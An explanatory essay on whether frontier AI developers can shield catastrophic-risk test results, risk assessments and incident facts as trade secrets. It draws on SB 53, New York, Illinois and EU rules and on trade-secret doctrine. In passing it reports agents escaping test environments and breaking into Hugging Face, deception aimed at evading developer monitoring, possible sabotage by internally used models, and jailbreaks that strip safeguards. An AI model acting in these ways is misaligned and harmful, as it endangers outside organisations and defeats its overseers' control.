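# Are Catastrophic Risk Findings About Frontier AI Models Trade Secrets?

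## What are catastrophic risk findings, and who asks to see them?

Catastrophic risk findings are what an AI company learns when it checks whether one of its models could help cause mass deaths or comparable damage. A company might learn that a model can break into a computer network unaided, that it gives expert help with a biological weapon, or that it has escaped from a test environment. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws under which companies must publish some of this material or give it to the state, and the European Union has its own rules. Companies also have a much older right to protect their trade secrets, which are roughly information that a business keeps secret and that has value because competitors do not know it. If a test result showing that a model is dangerous can be a trade secret, a company has a legal ground for keeping the danger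 from the public. It has grounds to withhold far less if only its testing method can be a trade secret.

### The models and the risks

Companies train foundation models on a very broad body of data, and people can then adapt them to many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, listed OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the frontier models of March 2025.

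Legislators used computing power to identify the most capable models because capability is hard to define in a statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

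California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

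The EU draws the boundary differently. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories to its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which spells out how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act, must assess "cyber offence" in general and also harmful manipulation. A test showing that a model makes a human hacker more effective is therefore clearly relevant under the Code, but less clearly so in California, where the cyberattack part of the definition concerns a model acting more or less alone.

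Some of the most sensitive findings concern models that the public has never used. Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. SB 53 uses the term but does not define it. It does define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the third party gets the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that earlier writers counted a model as internally deployed only if the developer alone could use it. They prefer to count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Under the narrower definition, a developer could stop reporting on a model the day it goes on sale, even if the model is still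 helping to build its successor. SB 53 refers to internal use of a developer's "frontier models" without requiring them to be unreleased, which seems to fit the wider definition better.

Internal use is a concern because of the access a model can have. According to Charnock and colleagues, a compromised or badly trained model with free access to a company's systems could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models.

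### Results, methods, assessments and incidents

A developer's file on a model contains four kinds of information. One is evaluation results, such as success rates, which show what the model can or will do based on tests. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026, before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark scores and disclosed a significant leap in the model's cyber capabilities.

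The evaluation method covers the tasks, prompts and tools the testers used, how they scored the results, and how much effort they put in. Some of this is public by design. RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, both published in 2025, are open benchmarks that test skill at AI research engineering and at programming. Even with an open benchmark, the developer must decide how to set up the model and how much computing power to give it, and Charnock and colleagues describe both benchmarks as difficult to run reliably.

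A recent test illustrates the difference between method and result. David Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses on its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). He found several new vulnerabilities. Who ran the test, how long it took and how much of the system it covered are information about method. The existence of the vulnerabilities is a result, and Anthropic's customers could understand it without knowing how he found them.

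A risk assessment is a developer's written judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, with reasons. For example, Anthropic's published Sabotage Risk Report assesses the danger that the company's own models might undermine its work from within. METR also examined this question, and Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions to help it do so. An assessment depends on test results, but also on how good the safeguards are, who can access the model and what the testers didn't try, so two careful people can rate the risk differently from the same scores.

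Incident facts are what happened when something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) describes several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations.

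Many such events fall outside the reporting duty. SB 53 obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident", and only four things qualify:

- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
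- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception category needs no injury, so CalMatters is slightly too strict in describing California's bar for reporting as deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has happened. Still, a developer whose agent broke into another company's server without hurting anyone or deceiving anyone at the developer probably has nothing to report in California. In the EU, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days.

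In an order issued on September 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom asked for advice on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but the statute has not changed.

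### Who receives the findings

Companies share findings in three main ways. They publish some in the "transparency report" or system card that accompanies a new model. They give others to regulators in confidence. For example, developers can submit incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use through a confidential portal run by the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and SB 53 restricts access to the internal-use material to staff with a specific need to know. Companies also share findings with outside evaluators, who often see the most. Under the EU Code, signatories should give evaluators adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards, and the recommended minimum is twenty business days with the model before release.

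Four laws or sets of rules drive most of this:

- California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a model, and to send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule; every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
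- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports, and a March 2026 amendment creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to handle the new reporting, according to MLex, in *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).
- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires regular summaries of risk from internal use and incident reports within 72 hours, as the Illinois Senate GOP explained in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and adds outside audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).
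- The EU's AI Act, through its Code of Practice, has signatories report serious incidents to the European AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and describe in their model reports how they use the model, including in developing other models.

The United States has no federal counterpart. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but one of its sponsors has since called for letting stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

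### An invented quarterly summary

SB 53 exempts the quarterly reports on internal use from California's public records law, so a reader cannot simply request one. The following summary, including the developer and every figure, is invented.

*Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, third quarter (invented example)*

- (a) The model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 4 of 10 runs.
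- (b) For those runs our testers gave it a set of hacking tools, a prompt they had refined over several weeks and a fixed budget of computing time.
- (c) We rate catastrophic risk from internal use as low, because a separate system monitors the model's actions and our staff review its changes to training code.
- (d) The model now leads a quarter of our research tasks.
- (e) On August 12 an agent running on the model reached an outside company's system.

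Line (a) is an evaluation result, (b) an evaluation method, (c) a risk assessment and (e) an incident fact. Line (d) is harder to place. It is closest to an evaluation result because it shows what the model can do, but it didn't come from a test, and a competitor could learn from it how the developer organises its research. Charnock and colleagues say a developer may reasonably hesitate to reveal things such as its internal workflows and how it divides its computing power.

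A real summary might be much less detailed. SB 53 requires "a summary of any assessment" but does not specify its contents, so a developer could plausibly send (c) with a sentence about (a) and leave out the rest. The developer would have to report (e) in a separate incident report only if it met the definition of a critical safety incident, and nothing in it suggests death, injury or deception.

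### Secret, withheld, and from whom

Arguments about documents like this one tend not to separate three questions: whether a finding is a trade secret, whether a law lets the company withhold it, and from whom the company may withhold it.

General trade-secret law determines whether line (a) is a trade secret, but the particular AI statute determines whether the developer may withhold it. SB 53 lets developers redact passages before publication to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer could therefore have a lawful reason to keep (a) off its website even if (a) is not a trade secret. A developer's wish for secrecy also doesn't prove that there is a trade secret to protect. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer might also prefer not to disclose how much autonomy its models have because the disclosure could attract public or regulatory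 scrutiny.

Whom the developer is keeping a finding from matters just as much. Even if line (b) is clearly a trade secret and the developer can black it out of a published report, it may not be able to do the same in a filing with the state. Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that the redaction clause in SB 53 covers only published documents, which "presumably" rules out redactions in documents that go only to the government. The wording supports her reading, since the clause begins with a developer that "publishes documents" and the provisions on confidential filings contain no similar permission.

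SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved, but does not require it to show them anything. Contracts determine what an evaluator sees of (a) or (b) and what it may repeat, and Martinez notes that these contracts typically come with non-disclosure agreements.

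## What makes information a trade secret?

An American company can claim a trade secret under state law, federal law or both. State law mostly follows the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model statute amended in 1985. Every state except New York has adopted some version of it, according to *Independent Economic Value* (2023). California's version is in section 3426.1 of its Civil Code. Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996, and its Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court. The European Union harmonised its members' definitions by directive the same year.

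### The four definitions

The Uniform Act protects "information", such as a formula, a compilation or a technique. The information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential", and that value must come from the fact that people who could profit from disclosing or using the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Its holder must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces the Act with the drafters' official comment.

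The federal definition, in the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), names more kinds of information than the Uniform Act but sets almost the same conditions. California's definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, differs from the Uniform Act's in only two places, both in the value condition. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) treats secrecy and value as separate conditions.

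| Element | Uniform Act | Federal law | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Information, with examples | All types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information | As in the Uniform Act | Information |
| Who must be ignorant of it | People who could profit from its disclosure or use | The same | The public, or other people who could profit from its disclosure or use | People in the circles that normally deal with such information |
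| Effect of being easy to find out | Disqualifies it | Disqualifies it | No such clause | Disqualifies it |
| Value | Independent economic value from secrecy, actual or potential | The same | The same | Commercial value because it is secret |
| Protection | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable measures by the owner | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable steps by whoever lawfully controls it |

None of these definitions excludes information about a danger, a defect or a crime. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) points out that virtually any secret information can qualify if its secrecy makes it commercially valuable. The exclusions are small. The EU directive's recitals (its introductory explanations) rule out trivial information and the skills that employees gain in ordinary work. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal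 courts in California and other western states, also excludes employees' personal skills. An engineer who leaves an AI company can therefore use her skill at testing models elsewhere, but perhaps not the test results.

According to a WIPO overview of EU law, the European wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) recounts that American negotiators tried and failed to have TRIPS recognise trade secrets as property; the treaty refers only to "undisclosed information" and bases its protection on unfair competition. American law does treat trade secrets as property, so a company there can challenge a disclosure law as a taking, as xAI did in *X.AI v. Bonta*.

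### Secret from whom?

The Uniform Act's drafters noted that different companies can independently discover the same thing and each have a trade secret in it. Protection ends when the main people who could profit from the information know it, even if the general public does not. The drafters' example was a method of casting metal that foundries know but outsiders don't. By the same rule, if all the leading AI developers knew that models above a certain size could find software flaws unaided, none of them could claim that general fact as a trade secret, although each might still claim details that the others lacked.

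Under the Uniform Act and federal law, information is also not a trade secret if a rival could readily ascertain it, for example from trade journals or reference books. A rival may lawfully buy a product and reverse engineer it, but the secret survives if that process is long and expensive. Graves (2025), a practising trade-secret lawyer, argues that courts often overlook the "readily ascertainable" test, tend to apply it to simple disputes over customer lists and not to complex technology, and confuse it with reverse engineering. California's definition omits the test, so the defendant has to raise ready ascertainability as a defence.

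A company need only take reasonable measures to protect a secret. The Uniform Act's comment mentions telling employees that a secret exists, restricting it to people who need to know it, and controlling access to the plant. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a rival's agents photographed the layout of a chemical plant from an aeroplane while du Pont was building it. A federal appeals court held that this was improper and that du Pont did not have to put a roof over the unfinished plant. Companies lose protection through carelessness, such as displaying the information or describing it in an advertisement.

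Sharing information under controlled conditions does not forfeit protection either, and the comment specifically mentions employees and licensees. The same reasoning should cover an outside evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, or a state agency that receives a report through a confidential portal. Publication does forfeit protection, so Anthropic can no longer claim the benchmark scores it published for Mythos as trade secrets, however valuable they were to rivals beforehand.

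### Value that comes from secrecy

A developer that restricts access to an alarming test result will have little trouble proving that it tried to keep the result secret. Proving that the result has independent economic value is harder, or ought to be. *The Value in Secrecy* (Hrdy, 2022) examines how courts apply and neglect this requirement. Hrdy rejects the view, held by many lawyers, that the requirement is redundant because nobody hides worthless information or sues over it. A company's best-kept secret may be worthless compared with what the rest of the industry knows, and companies sue for reasons that have little to do with the information. She also stresses that the statutes require the value to come from the secrecy.

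Hrdy identifies four ways a claim can fail, which she calls type, amount, causation and timing failures. Julia Haines, who reviewed a 2021 draft of the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes what courts have looked for. The value must be commercial rather than, for example, merely relational. It must be more than trivial, which is a low bar. The secrecy itself must add the value, and the value must be real or foreseeable, so outdated notes and fanciful future uses do not count.

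The causation test is the demanding one. Hrdy traces "independent economic value" to the older idea of a competitive advantage over rivals who lack the information. Haines contrasts a secret sauce recipe, which gives its owner this advantage, with a password, which does not, even though keeping it secret matters a great deal. A rival who learned the recipe could make the sauce. The test still leaves room for disagreement, and Hrdy found that courts in different places had reached opposite conclusions about whether religious scriptures were trade secrets.

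A California appeal court enforced the requirement in *People v. Laiwala* (2004). Sadrudin Laiwala, an engineer, had left his job with a "master key" connected to a system for protecting DVDs against copying, and a jury had convicted him of stealing a trade secret. The court reversed the conviction, although the key was secret and his employer evidently cared about it. According to Proskauer's summary, the company that licensed the system could have deactivated the key, and the prosecution had not shown that anybody except the employer could get economic value from it.

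Other courts have been much more generous to claimants. *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (Hrdy and Lemley, 2021) discusses courts that presume value from what the information cost to develop or from the company's efforts to hide it. If efforts to hide information prove its value, the value condition excludes nothing that a company has tried to hide. Development cost is also a poor proxy for value, since a developer could spend millions of dollars on a safety test and learn something no competitor would pay to know. *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value* (Dickinson) similarly criticises courts for shifting from competitive value towards evidence about the claimant alone.

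In *For What It's Worth*, a law-firm note, Indest (2023) writes that courts have recently taken the requirement more seriously, and Hrdy writes that "some" federal courts have begun to call out weak claims. For now, much seems to depend on the judge.

Judges who applied the trade secret requirements more strictly would not necessarily expose more harmful secrets. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) describes a hypothetical music-streaming service whose algorithm secretly discriminates against independent artists. The algorithm cost as much to build as a fair one would have, and the company guards it as closely. Proof of secrecy, protective measures and value shows "only that a firm privately values that information enough to keep it secret". To learn whether the algorithm was biased, a judge would have to examine it, which is what the journalists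 and advocacy groups asking for it want to do. Judges often lack the resources for this.

This is compatible with Hrdy's argument, but her test may treat a harmful algorithm differently from evidence of its harm. The test excludes information that gives no advantage over rivals, so a discriminatory algorithm that rivals would want to copy passes it. Buccafusco and colleagues observe that a company gains at least as much from hiding evidence of wrongdoing as from hiding innocent data. A court that accepts any private gain from secrecy would therefore protect both the algorithm and the evidence that it discriminates, while a court that follows Hrdy might not protect the evidence, because rivals may have no use for it.

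### "The public" in California

Of the current definitions, only California's mentions the public in its value condition. Under it, information can derive its value from not being generally known "to the public or to other persons" who could profit from it. The value condition in the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2011) referred only to "the public" until 2016, when Congress replaced that phrase with "another person who can obtain economic value".

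The difference could be large for risk findings. Suppose a test shows a model giving expert help with a nerve agent. Rivals might learn nothing useful from this, but customers might leave and lawmakers might act. On a broad reading of California's wording, it is enough that the public's ignorance is worth money to the developer, so the result could be a trade secret because it is damaging. The same reading would protect any product defect a manufacturer managed to hide. It would also protect facts that every developer knew but the public didn't, contrary to the drafters' foundry example.

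On a narrower reading, the condition about profiting applies to the public too. In the phrase "the public or other persons who can obtain economic value", the word "other" suggests that members of the public count because they, too, might make economic use of the information. *Laiwala* also supports this reading, because the court wanted evidence that someone besides the employer could gain from the key, although the case concerned a criminal statute and did not involve public embarrassment. In *United States v. Lange* (2002), a federal appeals court noticed the ambiguity in the old federal text and discussed whether "the public" might mean only the economically relevant public, but it did not need to settle the question to decide the case.

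The narrower reading seems better. It keeps the word "independent" meaningful and ties the value to use of the information, whereas the broad reading would turn a law about competition into a way to keep information from customers. But the statutory text doesn't rule out the broad reading, and that matters more here than elsewhere because a California court interpreting "trade secrets" in SB 53's redaction clause would probably begin with the Civil Code.

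European law leaves room for a similar argument. Recital 14 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive suggests that information has commercial value where its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests", among other things. Leaking proof that a product is dangerous would harm those interests. But the recital also refers to a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, and a court could doubt that hiding a danger from the people exposed to it is legitimate.

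### What the older law left out

American courts used to define trade secrets more narrowly. Section 757 of the first Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1939 summary of judge-made law, described a trade secret as something a business uses that gives it an advantage over competitors. A comment to the section said that a trade secret was a process or device for "continuous use" in operating the business. A formula for treating metal qualified, and a customer list could too. The comment excluded "single or ephemeral events in the conduct of the business", such as the terms of a secret bid for a contract, the salaries of particular employees, and the date fixed for announcing a new policy or bringing out a new model.

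Taken literally, these limits would have excluded many catastrophic risk findings from trade secret protection, because a single test result or a security breach on a particular day looks much more like a secret bid than a chemical formula.

Neither limit appears in the text of the Uniform Act, the federal statute, California's code or the EU directive. The Uniform Act's drafters deliberately dropped the continuous-use requirement, calling this a "reasonable departure", to protect someone who had not yet had the chance or the means to use a secret. They also wanted to cover negative know-how, such as proof from long and expensive research that a process will not work. A competitor would value that knowledge, although the company that has it will never use the process. The drafters' comment does not discuss the exclusion of single events, but the new definition requires no particular duration,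 and the American Law Institute's 1995 Restatement of Unfair Competition confirms that the information need not give a long-term advantage.

Time still matters, but now as part of the value condition. Hrdy and Lemley argue that a company can abandon a secret much as it can abandon a trademark, because information it has stopped using and does not expect to use again may no longer have independent economic value. For example, a secret bid can be a trade secret the day before an auction but have no value a week later. New York is the main exception to these rules, since its courts still draw on the 1939 definition, but a developer there could avoid the old limits by suing under federal law.

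### Confidential information that is not a trade secret

Companies often call information a trade secret when it is only confidential. Confidential commercial information is business information that is not a trade secret but that a government may still withhold from the public, on a separate legal basis. The federal Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request government records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold both trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information." Under this exemption, courts define trade secrets more narrowly than the definitions above do.

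Until 2019, most federal courts treated commercial information given to the government as confidential only if disclosing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to collect similar information in future. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

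After *Argus Leader*, information in the second category need not have competitive value. A company that sent a federal agency an embarrassing safety report under a promise of confidentiality might keep it from a newspaper without proving that any rival wanted it. But this protection covers only what an agency may withhold when somebody requests a record. It gives the company no right to sue a competitor who obtains the report another way. It also doesn't help a developer redact part of a report published under SB 53, because that law's redaction clause has no general ground for business confidentiality.

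A non-disclosure agreement can cover almost anything the parties agree to keep confidential, whether or not a competitor would care. Hrdy and Christopher Seaman argue in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024) that employment agreements commonly reach well beyond trade secrets. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while trade-secret law can also reach an outsider who acquires or discloses a secret when he knows, or has reason to know, that it came from someone breaking a duty of confidence. If an evaluator leaks a developer's test result to a competitor, the developer can sue the evaluator for breach of contract whether or not the result is a trade secret, but it has a trade-secret claim against the competitor only if the result meets the statutory definition. Having everyone sign a non-disclosure agreement helps the developer prove that it took reasonable measures, but not that the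 information has value. Hrdy warns that courts which skip the value condition risk "giving trade secret status to mere confidential information".

### A recipe and a failed inspection

Imagine a bakery that has perfected a rye bread recipe and has also just failed a hygiene inspection. The owners hired a consultant to do the inspection, so no public authority has the report, which records mice in the flour store. The owners keep the recipe and the report in the same safe, and the three employees who have seen them have signed non-disclosure agreements.

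A bakery's secret bread recipe is clearly a trade secret. Rivals don't know it and can't work it out from a loaf without great effort, and the bakery has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Its value comes from secrecy, since a rival who had it could bake the same bread. Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a specific recipe is easier to claim as a trade secret than general, high-level information, because a competitor could use the recipe to copy the product directly.

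The inspection report meets the conditions on secrecy and protective measures as well as the recipe does. Its secrecy is also worth money to the bakery, which would lose customers if they learned about the mice. But suppose every other baker in town read both documents and told nobody. The recipe would lose most of its value, while the report would lose none, because its value depends on customers, rather than rival bakers, not knowing about the mice. Under Hrdy's causation test, that is a good reason to say that the report is not a trade secret.

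The bakery could respond that the Uniform Act and federal law refer to people who could profit from the "disclosure or use" of information, and a rival could profit by disclosing the report in an advertisement. A court that read those words in isolation might accept this. But rivals could profit in the same way from disclosing anything discreditable about a business, so the argument would make every scandal a trade secret. In California the bakery could add that the public does not know about the mice, and in Europe that a leak would hurt its finances.

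The report might also describe a new way of storing dough that the bakery spent a year developing, and show that it makes the dough go mouldy after nine days. A rival about to try the same method could save a year's work by reading that page. The mould is as embarrassing as the mice, and customers would like to know about both, but the finding about the dough is negative know-how of the kind the Uniform Act's drafters meant to protect.

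## Do evaluation results meet the definition?

In the bakery's inspection report, the finding about mice mattered only to customers, but the finding about mouldy dough could save a rival a year's work. A score on a dangerous-capability test can resemble either. Line (a) of the invented summary records that a model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 4 of 10 runs. Whether this result is a trade secret depends on whether rivals can find it out and what they could do with it.

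### Can a rival find out the score?

The developer in the example has told only the state, through a confidential portal, so its rivals don't know line (a). But they may be able to measure it. If the developer sells access to the same model, a competitor can buy it, stage a similar attack on its own test network and count the successes. If that takes a few days, the score is readily ascertainable, so it fails both the Uniform Act's definition and the federal one, and in California the competitor has a defence.

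Whether evaluation results meet the definition depends largely on which version of the model the developer tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "pre-mitigation" model, which refuses no request, from a "post-mitigation" model, which has safeguards such as refusal training and filters. Customers normally get the post-mitigation model, so a rival who tests it learns how it behaves with safeguards, which may be very different from what it could do without them.

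To measure the model without safeguards, the rival would have to defeat them, either with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) or by fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues report that jailbreaks persistently succeed and that adversaries can readily bypass the checks on fine-tuning services. A determined rival could therefore estimate the pre-mitigation score, but it could not be sure how accurate the estimate was. If the developer's terms of service forbid jailbreaking, the two companies would also dispute whether the rival had used proper means. A developer can generally defend a pre-mitigation score as a secret much more easily than a post-mitigation score for a model already on sale.

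### What a rival could learn from it

The main argument that line (a) has competitive value is that rivals could learn from it how far the developer has got. A competitor might use it to decide whether to hurry a release or put more computing power into training for cyber skills. Hattingh goes further and suggests the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret, if the developer treats it as one and revealing it would weaken the developer's competitive position.

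This is plausible because finding out whether something is possible can be expensive. Suppose nobody knows whether a model of a certain size can break into a well-defended network unaided. A rival that learns one has done so can invest in the same direction with much less risk of wasting its money. But this value belongs mostly to the first developer to reach the capability. Once one company has announced it, the fifth company to reach it has little left to keep secret. Unfortunately, the public also has the most reason to want the news when the first company reaches the capability.

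Hattingh also observes that companies find it harder to claim general or abstract information as a trade secret, because it reveals less. A rival could use a score of "4 of 10" for planning but couldn't build a model from it. Planning information can still qualify under the modern definitions, which cover business information and don't require lasting value, but the company has to show that a rival could gain something from it.

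It may struggle to show that for line (a) as written. The line doesn't describe the network, so a rival can't tell whether the attack was hard. Ten runs are also very few. If they were independent, 4 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true success rate. A rival would learn only that the model sometimes succeeds at an unspecified attack. In Hrdy's terms, this could be an amount failure, meaning the advantage is too small to count. The same sentence would be worth considerably more if it reported 500 runs against a test network that every developer uses.

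### Failures as negative know-how

Line (a) also records six failures, which may count as negative know-how, or knowledge of what does not work. The Uniform Act's drafters wrote that the definition includes information with commercial value "from a negative viewpoint". *Severed Knowledge* (2025), an article by the law firm Jones Day, describes how the law moved from excluding such knowledge to recognising it, and cites *Avery Dennison v. Finkle*, a 2002 Connecticut case in which the court protected testing data that included dead ends. California generally protects negative trade secrets too, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret*, but courts have found them hard to distinguish from the general knowledge and experience that departing employees take with them.

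The six failures probably don't meet the definition of a trade secret. Negative know-how, or knowledge of what doesn't work, is useful because it can keep a rival from pursuing an approach that fails. A failed run shows only that this model is not reliable at the task, so a rival would still have to test its own model.

The result of a safeguard test is a better candidate for a trade secret. Suppose a developer spends four months training a model to refuse hacking requests, then finds that it completes the attack in 38 of 100 runs, compared with 40 of 100 before. A rival about to try the same training could save most of those four months by reading the result. Outsiders would also want to see it, since it shows that the safeguard hardly works. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report both scores because either alone can mislead. Whether a model with dangerous abilities is fit for controlled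 release may depend on how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. However, the scores help a rival only if it also learns what the training consisted of, because otherwise it can't tell which approach to avoid.

Some lawyers think the law should not protect negative knowledge at all. Charles Tait Graves, the practitioner who criticised courts for neglecting ready ascertainability, argued this in a 2007 article, and Ferzacca's *Transforming the Pile of Junk* (2020) sets out the argument. Critics say that protection traps employees in their jobs. An engineer "uses" a secret about what fails by not doing it again, so to avoid a lawsuit she would have to repeat every old mistake at her new company and, in the extreme case, spend as much time and money on it as before. They also say that protection contradicts the rule that employees own their general skills and experience, because much of an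 engineer's experience consists of knowing what went wrong. And if job changes speed up innovation, a rule that keeps employees where they are undermines one of the purposes of trade-secret law.

IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) defends the rule and advises people who change jobs to brush up on the state of the art, base their new work on general knowledge and accept that they may have to start over. That burden may be fair in the case of a paint manufacturer, but it seems too heavy for AI safeguards. If an engineer who knows that a safeguard fails can't say so at her next company, that company may rely on the safeguard when it releases a model.

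Still, Graves's argument does not show that the safeguard result falls outside the definition. His argument is about what a company may do to its former employees, and he assumes that knowing about failures helps a rival, which is most of what independent economic value requires. The drafters' comment also directly contradicts him. His criticism works better as a reason for courts to require a specific failed method before they treat a bad result as a trade secret. Ferzacca would keep the law as it is and have companies working on the same known problems agree by contract to share their failures through a central body.

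### Embarrassment, liability and regulation

If a newspaper printed line (a), the developer might lose customers. Someone harmed in a later cyberattack might use the score to show that the developer knew what its model could do, and a legislator might quote it in support of a stricter law. These losses could be far larger than anything at stake between competitors, but none of them comes from a competitor using the information.

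The bakery test separates the two. If every rival developer read line (a) and told nobody, the developer would lose a little, because its rivals would know more about its progress. Most of the harm would come from everyone else reading it. On the narrower reading of the value condition, only the competitive loss counts, so a trivial one isn't enough, however great the harm to the developer's reputation. In California, a developer could argue for the broader reading, under which it is enough that the information is valuable because the public doesn't know it.

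Bad motives don't disqualify a secret, though. The definitions require the information to have value to others who don't know it, whatever its owner's reason for hiding it. A developer that conceals a score purely for fear of lawsuits can still have a trade secret if rivals could profit from the score. Dickinson criticises courts for rejecting claims through categorical arguments about which types of information "count", and the same criticism would apply to a rule that evaluation scores never qualify.

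What other developers do with their scores is better evidence. If scores gave rivals a real advantage, companies would presumably not publish them voluntarily, and several have. Bowen and colleagues surveyed the safety reports available in early 2025:

| Developer and model | What it had published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores with and without safeguards on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a description of the methods |
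| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a version that seldom refuses had crossed set thresholds, but no results with safeguards on |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Dangerous-capability results with safeguards on, without specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | On those weapons, one sentence reporting no meaningful help to malicious actors; separate tests of cyber skills |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | A brief test of how rarely the model complied with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects |
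| DeepSeek, V3 | No safety evaluation |

Practice has since moved towards disclosure in at least some cases. Anthropic published its scores for Mythos, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish results when they release a model. A developer claiming that the same kind of score is a trade secret would have to explain how rivals could profit from seeing it, given that Anthropic apparently did not mind rivals seeing its scores.

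Evaluation results might be valuable to competitors even though companies publish some of them. Companies choose what to publish, and the gain in trust or publicity from a good report may outweigh a real loss to competitors. The survey also shows that there was no settled custom on publishing results in 2025. Anthropic's use of thresholds is a sensible middle course, since readers learn whether a model crossed a line while rivals don't get the exact number. One company's publication is evidence that such scores are worth little to rivals, but it doesn't reveal any other company's score.

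In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published findings on the cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities of four leading models without naming them. Readers could learn what the best models of the time could do but not which company was ahead, which is the information a competitor would value. This suggests that much of what the public needs to know can be published without revealing whatever trade secret a score contains, at least when an outsider tests several models at once.

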